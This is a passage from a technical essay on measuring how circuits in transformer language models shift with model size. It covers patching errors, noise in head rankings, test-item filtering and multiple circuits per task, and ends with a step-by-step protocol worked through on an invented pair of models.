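Zhang and Wang's results are weak evidence that the error grows with model size, because they include only one pair of models from the same family and 55 prompts. On factual recall, the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects, was 51.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 60.8% in Gemma 2 9B. The error was larger still in Pythia 410M, at 68.7%, although it is the smallest of the three. The task mattered much more than size, as errors on name tracking were only 15% to 22% in five models with 124M to 8B parameters.

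Model size may affect the comparison more through the compute that accurate methods require. Averaging gradients over several steps is more accurate, but Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this separately for each head takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more. A researcher with limited compute might use the accurate method on the small model and a crude one on the large model, and the two results would then have different biases.

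EAP-IG avoids this drawback, but it multiplies the average gradient by the whole change in an activation, and activations don't change evenly along the path between two prompts. Suppose an activation changes by 1.8 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 0, and by 0.2 in the second half, where it is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 2 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 1.0. Multiplying each step's change by its own gradient gives 0.2. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose the second calculation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. When they drew new prompts for two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, the circuits it found were generally at least as stable as EAP-IG's.

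The choice of method can change which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani found that the circuits EAP-IG located for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56 on average) than the circuits EAP-IG and RelP located for the same task (0.23).

Exact patching of a few components may correct much of this error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2. If errors are as concentrated in larger models, a researcher could screen heads with gradients and then directly patch those whose estimates are doubtful.

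### Smaller effects spread over more heads

Larger models have more heads, and several may together do what one head does in a smaller model. Xu first removed six heads from Pythia 410M, which reduced accuracy on an induction test by 43%. Xu then screened all 384 heads and found 11 induction heads. Removing these reduced accuracy from only 3.7% to zero. A 124M-parameter model had six induction heads, and the strongest was more than three times as selective as the strongest in Pythia 410M. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

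Models that process images show a similar pattern. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed groups of heads and looked at the answers that changed. In a 7B model, 85.5% of those answers could not be changed by any single head, compared with 35.3% in a 3B model. The paper attributes the difference to the models' different architectures. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), by contrast, compares CLIP image encoders of different sizes. It removed 31% of the heads in the smallest and 40% in the largest.

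If each head has a smaller effect, noise can determine which head ranks first. Suppose every head's measured effect has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In Pythia 160M, which has 144 heads, a head with a true effect of 6 will almost certainly rank first. The highest measured effect among the other 143 will average about 2.6, even if none of them has a true effect.

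Suppose Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, splits the same effect evenly among four of them. Each has a true effect of 1.5, and the highest measured effect among the four will average about 2.5. But the highest among the 1,020 heads with no true effect will average about 3.2, so the top head will usually be one of those.

This noise also biases the measured depth toward the middle of the model. Useless heads occur in every layer, so when one of them scores highest by chance, its relative depth will average about 0.5. A circuit at relative depth 0.8 in both models would therefore seem to move earlier in the larger one, and a circuit at 0.2 would seem to move deeper.

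Comparing the whole profile with chance helps to catch such errors. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) re-examined a method that had found bias-related heads concentrated in late layers. In a Qwen model, the heads' centre of mass was layer 11.7, compared with 13.5 for an even spread. In a Llama model, it was 13.7, compared with 15.5. Seven of eight versions of the analysis put the heads earlier than chance would, and none reproduced the late concentration.

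### Different models can take different tests

Researchers usually discard the items a model gets wrong, since these give little evidence of how it produces correct answers. Tigges and colleagues consider circuits generally not meaningful at early checkpoints, when the model still performs poorly. But keeping only the items each model answers correctly gives a large model a harder test than a small one.

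Suppose a small and a large model both solve easy items with components at relative depth 0.4, and the large model also solves hard items with components at 0.7. The small model solves 100 easy items and no hard ones, so its average depth is 0.4. The large model solves 100 of each, so its average is 0.55. The apparent shift of 0.15 comes entirely from the hard items.

The choice of test items can change the measured depth in real data too. In Pythia 1.4B, the location of Venkatesh's top-ranked head for factual recall shifted by almost half the model's depth when the test included only facts that all three Pythia sizes recalled correctly.

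Filtering by correctness also keeps lucky guesses. If a model answers 60% of two-choice questions correctly, it may solve 20% of them and guess on the other 80%, getting half of those right. Two-thirds of its correct answers would then be guesses. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B were close to 60% when asked whether a prompt was a test, so filtering would still leave guesses among the items for both models. Requiring a correct answer to two versions of each prompt, with the correct choice reversed between them, removes many of the guesses.

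Restricting the comparison to items that every model solves limits the result to easy items, because the weakest model determines which items remain. A large model may solve these items differently from harder ones.

### One task, several circuits

Even a fixed set of items may not lead to a single circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks. One variant of name tracking has three people instead of two. For each variant, they found a circuit in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, using the top 5% of edges. They then tested it on another variant of the same task in the same model. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit.

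| Result for a pair of variants | Pairs | Share of 136 | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 63% | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 5% | 0.45 |

These totals come mostly from one task, entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. Each prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. For name tracking, both circuits transferred in three of 21 pairs and neither did in four. For completing repeated sequences, both circuits transferred in all nine pairs, so some tasks seem to have a single circuit.

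A circuit with a high faithfulness score can still be a mixture of circuits for different tasks. Rai and colleagues combined addition and entity-binding prompts and extracted one circuit from Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the circuits extracted for each task separately. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

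Changing only a prompt's wording can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

Suppose a model can do a task with one of two circuits, at relative depths 0.3 and 0.7. If a small model uses the earlier circuit on 80% of prompts and a large model uses it on 40%, the average depth rises from 0.38 to 0.54 even though neither circuit has moved. Neither study compares depth or tests whether the number of circuits grows with size, so it isn't known how often this happens. Reporting depth separately for each circuit would show whether the circuits had moved or only their use had changed.

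### A protocol, applied to an invented pair

The following steps guard against these errors. As an invented example, take two models from one family. Model A has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and model B has 36 layers with 20 heads each. A researcher first zeroes one head at a time in the name-tracking task, using the prompts that each model gets right. The head with the largest effect is in layer 7 of A (relative depth 0.58) and layer 29 of B (0.81), counting from 1, so the circuit seems to move deeper by 0.22.

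1. **Fix the function and its causal test in advance.** The researcher decides to locate name movers. A head qualifies if it attends to the unrepeated name and copies it, and if it also shifts the answer when patched from a prompt with the names exchanged. The researcher also chooses the depth measure, the centre of mass of the qualifying heads, and decides that a shift below 0.10 is too small to matter.

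2. **Use shared items that every model solves.** Of 1,000 prompts in five templates, A gives the right answer to both versions of 500 and B to both versions of 940. They share 480, and the researcher uses only those, keeping a separate result for each template.

3. **Include several sizes and, where possible, several seeds.** Two sizes can test a claimed shift between them but can't establish a trend, so a full study would add more. Here the researcher has five training runs of each model.

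4. **Search all layers by two methods.** The researcher patches every head in both models. Because backups might still be hidden, the second method replaces each head's output with its average after the strongest name movers are already gone. Patching finds name movers in layers 9 and 10 of A, with effects of 0.30 and 0.20, and in layers 27, 29 and 31 of B, with effects of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10. The centres of mass are 9.4 and 28.8, or 0.78 and 0.80 in relative terms. The second method gives 0.77 and 0.81. The head in layer 7 of A fails the test from step 1. It is an S-inhibition head, and it ranked first only because backups compensated for the name movers.

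5. **Report whole depth profiles with bootstrap intervals.** The researcher plots the effect at every layer, then resamples the 480 prompts 5,000 times. The 95% interval for the shift is −0.02 to 0.05. This covers only the choice of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates that kind of instability from sensitivity to the method, which the comparison in step 4 addresses.

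6. **Add a control for general damage.** The researcher removes the name movers, then the same number of random heads from the same layers, and measures both name tracking and loss on ordinary text. Only the name movers harm name tracking, and neither removal affects the loss much. A head in layer 1 of B harms name tracking even more, but it also raises the loss on ordinary text by 1.5 nats per token, so its effect isn't specific to the task. The same check might explain the layer-0 heads in Qwen2.5. It works best for small circuits. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, one group of heads in Pythia 2.8B filled more than half of 17 layers, which left too few heads for a control from the same layers. For patching, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers another control. It compares a target token with its neighbour and checks that the intervention disturbs their activations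 equally but changes the answer only at the target.

7. **Compare the shift with the variation between seeds.** Across the five runs, the average depth is 0.78 in A and 0.80 in B, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.02. The standard error of the difference is 0.024, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.08 with so few runs. That rules out the original shift of 0.22. It also rules out a fixed layer index, which would put B's name movers at 0.26, and a fixed distance from the output, which would put them at 0.93. Stretching fits, and any remaining shift is below the 0.10 that the researcher set in step 1.

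With only one run of each model, the researcher would still have estimated 0.02 but would have had no interval from step 7. The spread across runs of a smaller model in the same family could roughly substitute for that interval, and a shift within that spread would remain unresolved.
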